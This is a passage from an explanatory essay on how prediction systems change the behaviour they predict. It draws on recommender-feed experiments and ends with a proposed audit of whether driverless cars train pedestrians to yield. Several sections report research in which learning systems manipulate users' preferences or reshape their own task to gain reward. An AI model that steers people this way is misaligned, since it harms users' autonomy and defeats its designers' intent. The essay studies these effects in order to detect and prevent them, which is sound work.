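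Ashton and Franklin acknowledge the deeper problem that a system could also change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but the jaywalking campaigns suggest that a determined effort can shift them within a decade. The Detroit children who convicted their classmate might well have said they were glad to have learned to stay out of the road. A city's residents could have approved a change in a 1930 survey that they would have rejected in 1920. Asking people before the machines arrive avoids this problem, but they then have to judge a habit they haven't yet formed.

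## What recommender systems show about feedback loops

Nobody has taken the delivery robots out of Seoul to see whether people go on stepping aside. On social media, researchers have run roughly equivalent tests by switching recommendation algorithms on or off for thousands and sometimes millions of people. These algorithms, also called recommender systems, choose the videos, posts or songs that each person sees. They work in a loop:

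1. The system predicts how likely a person is to click on each item, or how long they will watch it.
2. It shows the person the items with the highest scores.
3. It records what the person does with them.
4. It retrains on these records, and the new predictions determine what it shows next.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a recommender system on one of China's largest short-video platforms in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates, scores them by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform has no record of how that user would have reacted to the millions of other candidates.

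### One set of clicks, several explanations

Suppose someone clicks equally often on cooking and chess videos in January, but by June 90% of their clicks are on cooking. Their tastes may not have changed. If the feed now shows nine cooking videos for every chess video, and the person still clicks on half of each, 90% of their clicks will be on cooking. Alternatively, months of cooking videos may have made the person like cooking more. Or the person may like chess as much as ever but avoid clicking on it, because one click fills the feed with chess videos.

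An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show the person equal numbers of cooking and chess videos, chosen at random. If the person clicked on both equally, the feed had only biased the records. If the person still preferred cooking, the researchers could tell them that their clicks no longer affected what they would see. A sudden return to chess would suggest that they had been acting strategically, and a continued preference for cooking would suggest that their taste had changed.

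Luo and colleagues blame biased data for a health campaign that backfired. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to bed. It raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users for about a week. In a sample of 200,000 people, half of them from this group, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

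According to Luo and colleagues, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and never got the data to correct the mistake. Such a feed is close to performatively stable, since retraining it on its own records leaves it almost unchanged. The campaign showed these people celebrities, and the system learned from their response.

The effects are surprisingly large for such a small intervention. The boost stopped once a user had received a single reminder, and only 18.5% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. People's tastes may also have changed, since a friendly message from a film star might make someone like film stars more. The platform could have tested this by leaving the campaign week out of the training data for half of the treated users. If the extra use had then disappeared only in that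 half, the lasting change was in the software rather than in users' tastes.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports something close to the random-feed test, on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million users got randomly chosen posts, while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. The study focused on "toxic" posts, which attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer of these posts, but were 18% more likely to share one when they saw it. They spent 35% less time on the platform, and the most affected users moved to other apps.

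A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, though it could have detected a change as small as 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that behaviour on the platform depends mostly on users' existing tastes. In a model fitted to the data, a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. But tastes acquired over years may take longer than a month to fade.

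### A model in which tastes drift

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model the possibility that recommendations do change tastes. They represent a person's tastes as an arrow *p* and an item as an arrow *q*, both of length 1. The directions might stand for genres or themes. The person's affinity for the item, written *p·q*, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the person consumes the item, their tastes become

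*p* + η(*p·q*)*q*,

rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel.

Take someone with an affinity of 0.2 for political videos and an η of 0.2. If *q* points along the first axis, their tastes are (0.2, 0.98). One political video adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the first number, giving (0.24, 0.98), and rescaling turns the 0.24 into 0.238. The change is tiny, but the next pull is slightly stronger because the person now likes politics slightly more. If the system keeps showing the same item, the affinity *a* after *t* rounds follows from

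1/*a*² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2*t*) × (1/*a*₀² − 1),

where *a*₀ is the starting affinity. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so *a* approaches 1, or −1 if it started out negative.

| Rounds | Starts at 0.2 | Starts at −0.2 | Starts at 0.2, with boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.84 |

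Two people who began with mild and fairly similar tastes are at opposite extremes after 20 rounds. Dean and Morgenstern show that the drift continues, more slowly, even if people become less impressionable with time, with η shrinking in proportion to the number of rounds.

They also mention research in which people quickly got bored with very similar recommendations. Boredom works against the drift, but their model leaves it out. The last column of the table adds a crude version, in which η changes from 0.2 to −0.2 whenever the affinity is above 0.8, so that further similar recommendations lower the affinity. The affinity then stops climbing and oscillates between about 0.73 and 0.85. So whether tastes run to an extreme depends on whether people tire of an item before they are fully converted to it, which we can't determine from the mathematics.

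If a person never gets bored, the system can repeat almost anything they mildly like until they love it, without having to find what they like best. It will then appear to predict their tastes very well.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues as one of the earliest of the feedback loop between recommenders and users, and says that echo chambers and filter bubbles emerged from that loop. In the paper's own model, the recommender treats users' tastes as fixed, although its recommendations influence them. It is more likely to polarise users if it seldom recommends anything other than what has worked before.

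### Steering that nobody asked for

An engineer can reward a recommender for the next click or for all the clicks over a longer period. Suppose a person clicks on puzzles 60% of the time, however often they appear. The same person clicks on angry political posts only 50% of the time at first, but each one they see raises the rate by 5 percentage points. A system that maximises the next click always shows a puzzle. Over ten showings, though, puzzles get 6 clicks on average and political posts get 7.25. The totals are equal after five showings, so a system rewarded for clicks over six or more gets more reward by changing what the person wants.

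*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple system that learned by trial and error came to tamper with users' preferences. This happened because exposure to opposing views polarised the simulated users.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the problem can come back even when a system is rewarded only for the next click. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. The change can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system would exploit such a shift without its designers intending it.

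In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be zero in the next round. If the second number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 on average in the next round. An ordinary learner never learns to do this, because it adjusts its predictions only to reduce the current error.

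Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, a common way of tuning such systems. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had less error later, so the selection process copied it. With enough learners, this mistake often became the dominant behavior. Selection favored learners that had changed their own task, even though error was defined as before.

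The second test offers a choice that earns half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A system that maximises only its current score should always take the half point. Selection again produced systems that gave it up to avoid the later loss. One common learning method also led to this behaviour without selection, in three of five runs. Because that method seldom changed its behaviour, the rounds in which it gave up the half point mostly came after rounds in which it had done the same, so they escaped the one-point loss. The method wrongly attributed the higher scores in those rounds to giving up the half point in the same round, so the system gave it up without having any long-term goal.

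The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. Any improvement a learner makes to its environment then benefits the next learner placed there, so the first learner gains no advantage over its rivals. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in both tests, although it still appeared up to 20% of the time with only ten learners and selection after every round.

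Context swapping didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site. There, showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Selection among 20 learners made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the readership faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader was left. Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it shows that a change in the training method can increase steering, but not that real news sites steer their readers. Carroll and colleagues have proposed penalising unwanted shifts directly instead.

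### Experiments on real feeds

The strongest field evidence of a lasting effect comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

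Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the other way had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.453), and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an equal shift back. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their hostility towards the other party.

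Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain part of this asymmetry. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. Among the roughly 550 users with available data, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Posts from followed accounts keep appearing in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. The algorithm's influence may therefore last because users still follow these accounts, even if their views would otherwise have changed back.

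Another explanation is possible, because the researchers didn't choose which feed people were using beforehand. People who had picked the chronological feed may react more to new material. A more convincing test would switch the algorithm on for one group and later off for the same people.

The asymmetry also affects how to read experiments that find no effect. An experiment that replaces an algorithm people have used for years tests whether the algorithm's influence fades, not whether it ever had any. This limitation applies to Kalra's survey result and to a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed.

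Other null results come from very short exposures. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the results provide little evidence about effects over months.

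Longer experiments have found small effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving hostile political posts down the feed made people feel 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding such posts made them feel 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when these posts were moved down, and more when they were added, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

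*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months with 9,386 people. On average, the five rankings lowered an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. The rankings had no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

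Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's account, calls this a small change and says the survey questions placed in people's feeds showed no effects. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes, and its p-value was just below 0.05, so the result could be due to chance. Piccardi and colleagues' similar finding makes that less likely.

If tastes drifted as they do in Dean and Morgenstern's model, six months of a different feed should have moved people much further than one week. The two experiments show no sign of this. The comparison is loose because the experiments changed different posts and measured slightly different things. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. Even so, the results fit better with tastes that shift a little and then stop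 than with tastes that drift steadily to an extreme.

### People who train their feeds

A recommender normally treats a click as a sign of what a person likes. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) tested whether people also click to influence what comes next. The researchers analysed the behaviour of 657 people using a music player that picked songs at random, so participants' actions could not affect the selection. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long people listened.

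People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second group. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who thought the study was about the general public's taste. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to get through more music and give more feedback.

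Participants may partly have been doing what the instructions seemed to ask for. But Cen and colleagues point out that people who expected recommendations also used the player's pause, back and skip-ahead controls more (p = 0.04), which no instructions mentioned. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to steer recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked for fear of being shown too many of them, browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

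People can also protect themselves by using a platform less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who cut back when they notice their opinions drifting. The platform in the model profits from what they consume, so it has an incentive to keep them consuming.

### From feeds to crossings

Driverless cars and recommenders can both learn from responses they helped cause, and some of the resulting problems are the same. Krueger and colleagues' second test suggests how a fleet could become assertive without anyone planning it. Suppose cars have been assertive in one city for a year and cautious in another. People in the first city have learned to wait, so assertive driving goes smoothly there. In the second city, people step into the road, and the few times a car keeps going, it ends up braking hard. Software trained on records from both cities could learn that assertive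 driving works well, when it went smoothly because people had spent a year learning to wait.

Selection among software versions could have the same effect. If a company tries several versions of its driving software for months at a time and keeps those with the shortest journeys, it may favour a version that has trained people to yield, even though each version plans only for the current encounter. This example is hypothetical.

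A change in who uses a crossing could also look like a change in habits. Kalra's users left for other apps, and pedestrians who dislike waiting for cars may find another route. If only patient people still used the crossing, the records would show more yielding even though nobody had become more willing to yield.

The X experiment suggests looking for whatever might preserve a change after its cause is gone. On a street, a fence, a new rule or a parent's warning to a child could have an effect similar to that of the list of followed accounts on X.

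The small effects on attitudes in feed experiments don't rule out a large effect on how pedestrians behave. A person can ignore a recommended video at no risk, and two people can watch the same video without getting in each other's way. At a crossing, only one side can go first, and a mistake can kill. Pedestrians can therefore start yielding as soon as cars stop giving way, even if what they want hasn't changed, and no feed experiment measures that kind of pressure. But because they don't prefer to yield, they may also stop sooner once cars give way again than they would if their wishes had changed.

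Strategic behaviour in recommender systems is also a poor guide to how pedestrians will act around driverless cars. A listener who skips a song can expect better recommendations, but a driverless car presumably keeps no profile of each pedestrian, so someone who stands firm can't expect cars to treat them differently later. People also can't avoid the street they live on as easily as they can close an app.

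Measurement should be easier on a street than in a recommender system. Researchers who study recommenders have to infer people's tastes from clicks and surveys, but a street camera can record who went first, although it can't record who wanted to go first.

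## How to detect that a system is changing who yields

A company can't determine from the accuracy of its forecasts alone whether people are learning to wait for its cars. In the earlier cut-off example, forecasts of 20% and 80% yielding were equally accurate, because each brought about the behaviour it predicted.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence people and still be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, and that they can pass much stricter tests than being right on average.

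These tests rely on outcome indistinguishability. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) explains this idea by comparing a world where people's outcomes are real with one where a computer draws them at random from the forecast probabilities. The forecasts pass if no test in a chosen set can tell the two worlds apart. One test for a car might check whether 60 to 70% of people with pushchairs yielded when the software gave them a 60 to 70% chance of yielding.

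Perdomo's theorem starts with a learning method that can keep its forecasts in line with the outcomes on every test in the set, even if an opponent picks the outcomes. Engineers run this method on real people for many rounds and let each forecast influence the person it is about. They then forecast each new person's behaviour with a model picked at random from those rounds. With high probability, these forecasts pass every test to within a small error, which shrinks tenfold with 100 times as many rounds.

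The theorem assumes that forecasts may change what people do, but not who turns up. It also requires that outcomes lie within a fixed range and that the software be free to choose at random. People's reactions can be arbitrarily abrupt, but they may depend only on the person's features and the current forecast. These conditions would fail on a street if people began to avoid a crossing, or if they waited today because of how cars drove last month.

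Perdomo also gives an example in which good test results reveal little about how forecasts affect behavior. In a version set at a crossing, pedestrians yield 1 percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and 1 point less often if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but software that switches randomly between 50% and slightly more is right on average. It passes every test that doesn't change abruptly with the forecast. Half of the pedestrians yield, and the software can't tell which half. The test results don't show that the same people would yield 1% of the time if the forecast were 0%, and 99% of the time if it were 100%.

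Nobody has shown that the forecasts in real cars are like this. But a company can't cite accurate forecasts as evidence that its cars haven't changed how people behave.

### Drift that would have happened anyway

Yielding can also rise for reasons outside the system, such as a new bus stop. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls such change "intrinsic drift" and uses "performative drift" for changes that a model's own predictions cause.

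A comparison group helps to separate the effect of driverless cars from other causes of change. Suppose yielding rises from 20% to 25% on streets with driverless cars, and from 20% to 23% on similar streets without them. The cars account for about 2 of the 5 points, as long as both sets of streets would have changed by the same amount without the cars. If people who learned to wait for driverless cars also wait on the other streets, the true effect is larger.

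Sometimes an apparent change in who yields comes only from a change in the records. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a music streaming service whose users seem to become less active. The users may be losing interest, or a database fault may be filling in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. They tried to estimate how well a model was performing on such data, using a score from 0 to 1. A method that assumed the users had changed was off by 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when the database was at fault. At a crossing, a misaligned camera could miss people as they step out, making it look as if more people are yielding.

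Standard drift detectors don't solve the problem either. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested DDM, which signals drift when a model's errors increase. It never detected performative drift, because a self-fulfilling loop can make a model's errors less frequent. They also tested ADWIN, which monitors the data instead of the errors. It detected all but the weakest loops when paired with a model that caused them, but it can't distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift.

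### The checkerboard test

Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore designed a detector that interferes with the predictions, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD). It works in three stages:

1. The detector ignores the model and predicts by a fixed pattern. It divides the range of one feature into bands and predicts "yes" for every case in one band and "no" for every case in the next. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps the predictions, and it keeps swapping them after each trial.
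2. It compares the first cases in each trial with the last ones. For each class, it calculates how the share of correctly predicted cases changed during the trial, and how the share of incorrectly predicted cases changed.
3. It runs a statistical test on these two sets of changes. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it reports performative drift.

Suppose a lender predicts that everyone with a below-average income will repay and everyone else will default, then reverses these predictions after 1,000 applications. If people who get loans encourage others like them to apply, low-income applications will become more common during the first 1,000 and high-income applications during the next 1,000. A recession might also bring in more low-income applicants, but its effect wouldn't reverse every 1,000 applications.

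On artificial data, with 100,000 cases per run, the detector usually found strong feedback, and longer trials helped it find weaker feedback. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this rate low, but they had set the test's threshold at 1%. Even with a separate test for each of two classes, that threshold should produce false alarms in only about 2% of runs.

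They then used real records of water quality, loans and credit card fraud. None of these contained known performative drift, so they added it by making a record more likely to appear again after a certain prediction. Detection was nearly perfect for water and loans except at the weakest setting. It failed completely for credit cards, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. These tests show that the detector can find the kind of loop its designers built into the data, but not how often it would find one that arose by itself.

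The detector is also less reliable when sudden outside changes come more often than the swaps, and it can give a wrong result when a group of cases drifts from one band to another. A more serious problem for yielding is that it can't detect a loop that has already settled. In one experiment, a deployed model that handled some of the cases soon brought the data to a stable state, and detection fell noticeably when the model handled just a quarter of them. If people had got used to a fleet years ago, the detector might find no drift even though they had lost priority.

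CB-PDD also looks for changes in which cases turn up, whereas yielding concerns how people behave in those cases. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a simpler test that suits yielding better. Before deploying a model, researchers assign predictions to people at random, then compare the outcomes of those who got different predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried this on a fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. Treating position as the "prediction", they found that it affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that samples of 100,000 revealed it only about half the time.

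A comparison of averages can also miss effects that cancel out. If assertive cars made timid people wait and provoked bold people into stepping out, the overall rate of yielding might not change.

### What existing records can reveal

Both tests require deliberately arbitrary predictions, which could be dangerous in a moving car. A company might prefer to look for the effect in its existing records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows when this is possible. The records must include each prediction, the person's features and what the person did, but even that is usually not enough.

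The difficulty is the lack of coverage described earlier. If a car always keeps going when people are looking at their phones, even a huge set of records can't show whether the phone or the car kept them on the kerb. In a simulation of this problem, a standard learning method attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, including the part caused by people's own features.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three ways out:

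- **The forecasts include some randomness.** Similar people then get different forecasts, and analysts can compare what they do. Engineers may have added the randomness for another reason, such as privacy. In the simulations, even a little was enough.
- **The forecasts follow a more complicated pattern than people's own behaviour does.** Suppose people's tendency to wait rises in a straight line with their distance from the kerb, but the forecast follows a curve. Any matching curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecast. This works only if the line really is straight, which the records can't prove.
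- **The forecasts fall into a few categories.** If a car keeps going whenever it is at least 95% sure that someone will yield, people at 94.9% and 95.1% are nearly identical, but the car treats them differently. A jump in yielding at the cut-off is therefore an effect of how the car drives. It applies to people near the cut-off, and extending it to others requires further assumptions.

A comparison at the cut-off is probably the most practical of these for a company that logs its forecasts. But it can't detect a learned habit of deferring to the cars, because people on either side of the cut-off have lived with the same cars for equally long, so the habit affects both groups equally and drops out of the comparison. All three methods also assume that a forecast about one person doesn't affect anyone else, which is often false when a group is waiting to cross.

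### How far a firm can move people

An effect can be real but too small to matter. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of its size. For each change that a firm could make to its system, one works out how far each person's behaviour would differ from what it is now, and averages this over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. In symbols,

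P = max over *f* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))],

where *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, *z_f*(*u*) is what they would do if the firm made change *f*, and dist is the difference between the two.

If 20% of people yield to a company's cars today, and 80% would yield if the company made the cars assertive, the company's performative power over yielding is at least 0.6. Performative power is a maximum over the changes the company could make, so the effect of any one of them gives a lower bound. An investigator doesn't need to know what the company wants or whether it plans to make the change.

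In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, competition can reduce a firm's power to zero, because customers can leave for an equally good rival. This offers pedestrians little protection, because they don't choose which company's cars drive down their street.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound on how much a search engine can steer what people click. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random, and collected about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks. When the page also had adverts or shopping boxes above the results, it lost 66%. The effect of position was central to a European antitrust case in which Google's parent company was fined €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

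The researchers didn't need Google's cooperation, because the extension changed the page on the user's own computer. Outsiders have no similar way to change how a company's cars drive. Researchers could run their own vehicle, as Soni and Fox did in Lincoln, but one vehicle is unlikely to change a neighbourhood's habits. The extension also measured only how people responded to each page as they saw it, not whether months of rearranged results had changed how they search.

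### An audit of who yields

To find out whether cars are changing people's habits, someone would have to vary how the cars drive and keep watching for long enough. Suppose a company agreed to let independent researchers do this at one crossing in each of 60 neighbourhoods, far enough apart that few people regularly use two of them. The audit could run as follows:

1. For four weeks, the cars drive as usual while cameras record a baseline.
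2. For eight weeks, a lottery decides every Monday whether the cars in each neighbourhood keep their current setting or use a more cautious one, which stops for anyone waiting to cross. This measures people's immediate response.
3. A new lottery assigns 30 neighbourhoods to each setting for six months, which gives habits time to form.
4. All the cars switch to the cautious setting, and the cameras keep recording for another six months.

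The last stage tests whether waiting has become a habit. The cars now drive the same way everywhere, so if people still wait more often in the neighbourhoods that had the current setting, the difference must come from what they learned there. The comparison of drivers cutting in ahead of Waymos had no such stage.

The researchers would have to define an encounter before they saw who yielded, for example as a person within a metre of the kerb and a car less than six seconds away. For each encounter they would record who went first, how many seconds each side lost compared with an empty road, and how close they came to a collision. The delays matter because a person who goes first after waiting 20 seconds for several cars hasn't gained much. The researchers would also count how many people use each crossing, in case people who dislike waiting go elsewhere. They could also ask a sample of people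 whether they had wanted to cross.

They would make the same recordings for human-driven cars at the same crossings. If people in the neighbourhoods with the current setting also began to wait more often for human drivers, the habit would have spread. But human drivers may copy the driverless cars, so the researchers should compare only encounters in which the human drivers approached in a similar way.

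| What the cameras record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More waiting under the current setting, which disappears in the last stage | People adjusted to the driving but formed no habit |
| More waiting under the current setting, which continues in the last stage | People formed a habit of deference |
| More waiting for human drivers as well | The habit spread |
| Less waiting under the current setting | People learned to get past the more assertive cars |
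| The same increase under both settings | Something other than the setting caused it, or people carried the habit between neighbourhoods |

In terms of the three-part test for erosion, the audit would measure shrinkage and persistence, but not whether people had chosen the change.

### How many encounters it would take

Suppose 20% of people yield under the cautious setting and 25% under the current one. For a comparison of two percentages, the usual formula for the number of encounters in each group is

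*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Their unrounded values give about 1,091 encounters per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives only 536, but at that size the expected result is exactly at the significance threshold, so the audit would miss a real difference about half the time.

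Even 1,091 is too few, because the formula treats every encounter as independent. People at one crossing share the same traffic, the same road layout and often the same habits, and some of them will appear in the recordings every day. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of encounters at each crossing and ρ measures how alike they are. With 200 encounters per crossing, the numbers are:

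| ρ | Typical spread in yielding between crossings | Encounters per group | Crossings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1,091 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 3,262 | 17 |
| 0.02 | 5.7 points | 5,433 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 points | 11,946 | 60 |

The 60 neighbourhoods in the audit would therefore be just enough if ρ were 0.02. Nobody seems to have published the real value, and crossings could easily differ by more than that. The baseline helps because the researchers can compare each crossing with its own past, which removes any differences that stay constant.

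More recording at the same crossings helps little. With ρ at 0.02, a single crossing can never provide more information than 50 independent encounters. The audit would need at least 22 crossings per group, no matter how many people it filmed.

Persistence is harder to detect than the original change. If half of the 5-point rise survived into the last stage, the researchers would have to distinguish 20% from 22.5%. That takes about 4,200 independent encounters per group, almost four times as many as detecting the full rise.

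Rare events would need a much larger study. If one encounter in 1,000 were a near miss, 5,433 encounters would include about five, far too few to show which setting is safer. If one pedestrian in 100 used a wheelchair, each group would include about 54 encounters with wheelchair users. Recruiting wheelchair users separately would be better than relying on enough of them passing the cameras.

### What stands in the way

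In cities where driverless cars have run for years, it is too late to record how people behaved before the cars arrived. The audit can still compare two settings without that baseline. But, as with the feed experiments, a null result could mean either that the setting never affected people or that an old habit was fading too slowly to show. Filming crossings in cities that driverless cars haven't reached would be cheap and would avoid this problem there.

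Companies also control most of what an audit needs. Anyone can film a public crossing where the law allows it, but only the company can change the setting or supply its software's forecasts. A company has little reason to volunteer for a study that might show its cars taking priority from people. Without its help, researchers can record whether yielding changes over time and compare streets with and without driverless cars, but they will be much less confident about the cause.

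The hardest objection is ethical. People in the search engine study had the extension on their own browsers, but pedestrians can't opt out of the cars on their street, and a mistake could injure them. The audit above reduces this problem by comparing the current setting only with a more cautious one, so no neighbourhood gets more assertive cars than it already has. Caution has risks too, since a human driver may run into the back of a car that stops unexpectedly. An independent board would have to approve both settings and be able to halt the study.

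Telling people about the study seems right, but it could distort the results. People who read a notice about cautious cars might step out to test them, as some subjects in Lincoln did. One compromise would be to announce the audit citywide without revealing which neighbourhoods had which setting.

Companies already change how their cars drive without asking pedestrians, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive. Choosing randomly between two settings that the company could lawfully use anyway adds little risk to this practice and, unlike an ordinary software update, would show how the change affected people.

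Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is so subtle that only costly or unethical experiments could detect it, deploying the model may be inappropriate. This seems too strict for driverless cars. Keeping them off the road because nobody could rule out a 5-point rise in yielding would mean giving up a large reduction in injuries.

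## How the drift could be prevented

If people were learning to wait for a company's cars, the company could change how it trains the driving software, or it could restrict how the cars drive, regardless of what the software has learned. Lawmakers could also force it to act. Much of the research on training comes from recommender systems and the theory of forecasting, so it needs some adapting before it can be applied to streets.

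### Penalising a system for changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making a recommender pay for the changes it causes in its users. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers train a model of users on past records of what the system showed and what people chose. The model estimates people's preferences and predicts how they would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.
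2. They pick "safe" preferences for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences people started with, and those they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random.
3. They reward the recommender for the sum of three scores: how much people engage with its items now, how much they would have engaged with the same items under their starting preferences, and how much under the random-feed preferences.

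A recommender that turned chess fans into fans of angry politics would do well on the first score and badly on the other two.

Nobody can observe real preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were easier to please, which gave a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to shift users towards those preferences.

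| Recommender | Engagement now | Same items, starting preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The large gains in the last two columns are expected, because training rewarded the penalised recommender for them.

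The recommenders in the table learned from the simulated users themselves, whereas a company would have to rely on its estimated model. Training on the estimated model worked nearly as well, with a total score of 15.52 instead of 16.05. But the model put the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, so it could help a company choose between designs, but it would have understated the harm done by the worse one.

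A car's planner could use a similar penalty. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that slowing down delays the car by 5 seconds and a late, hard stop delays it by 10. If 70% of people now yield, driving on causes an average delay of 3 seconds, so an ordinary planner drives on. A penalised planner would add the average delay from driving the same way among people who still had their old habits. If only 20% of them would have yielded, the total is 3 + 8 = 11 seconds for driving on and 5 + 5 = 10 for slowing down, so the car slows.

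With equal weights, however, keeping going becomes the car's better-scoring choice again once more than 80% of people have learned to wait, so the penalty stops working when that habit is strongest. Engineers could give people's old habits more weight, but they would first need to learn what those habits were from records made before the cars arrived or on similar streets without them.

### When honest forecasts score worse

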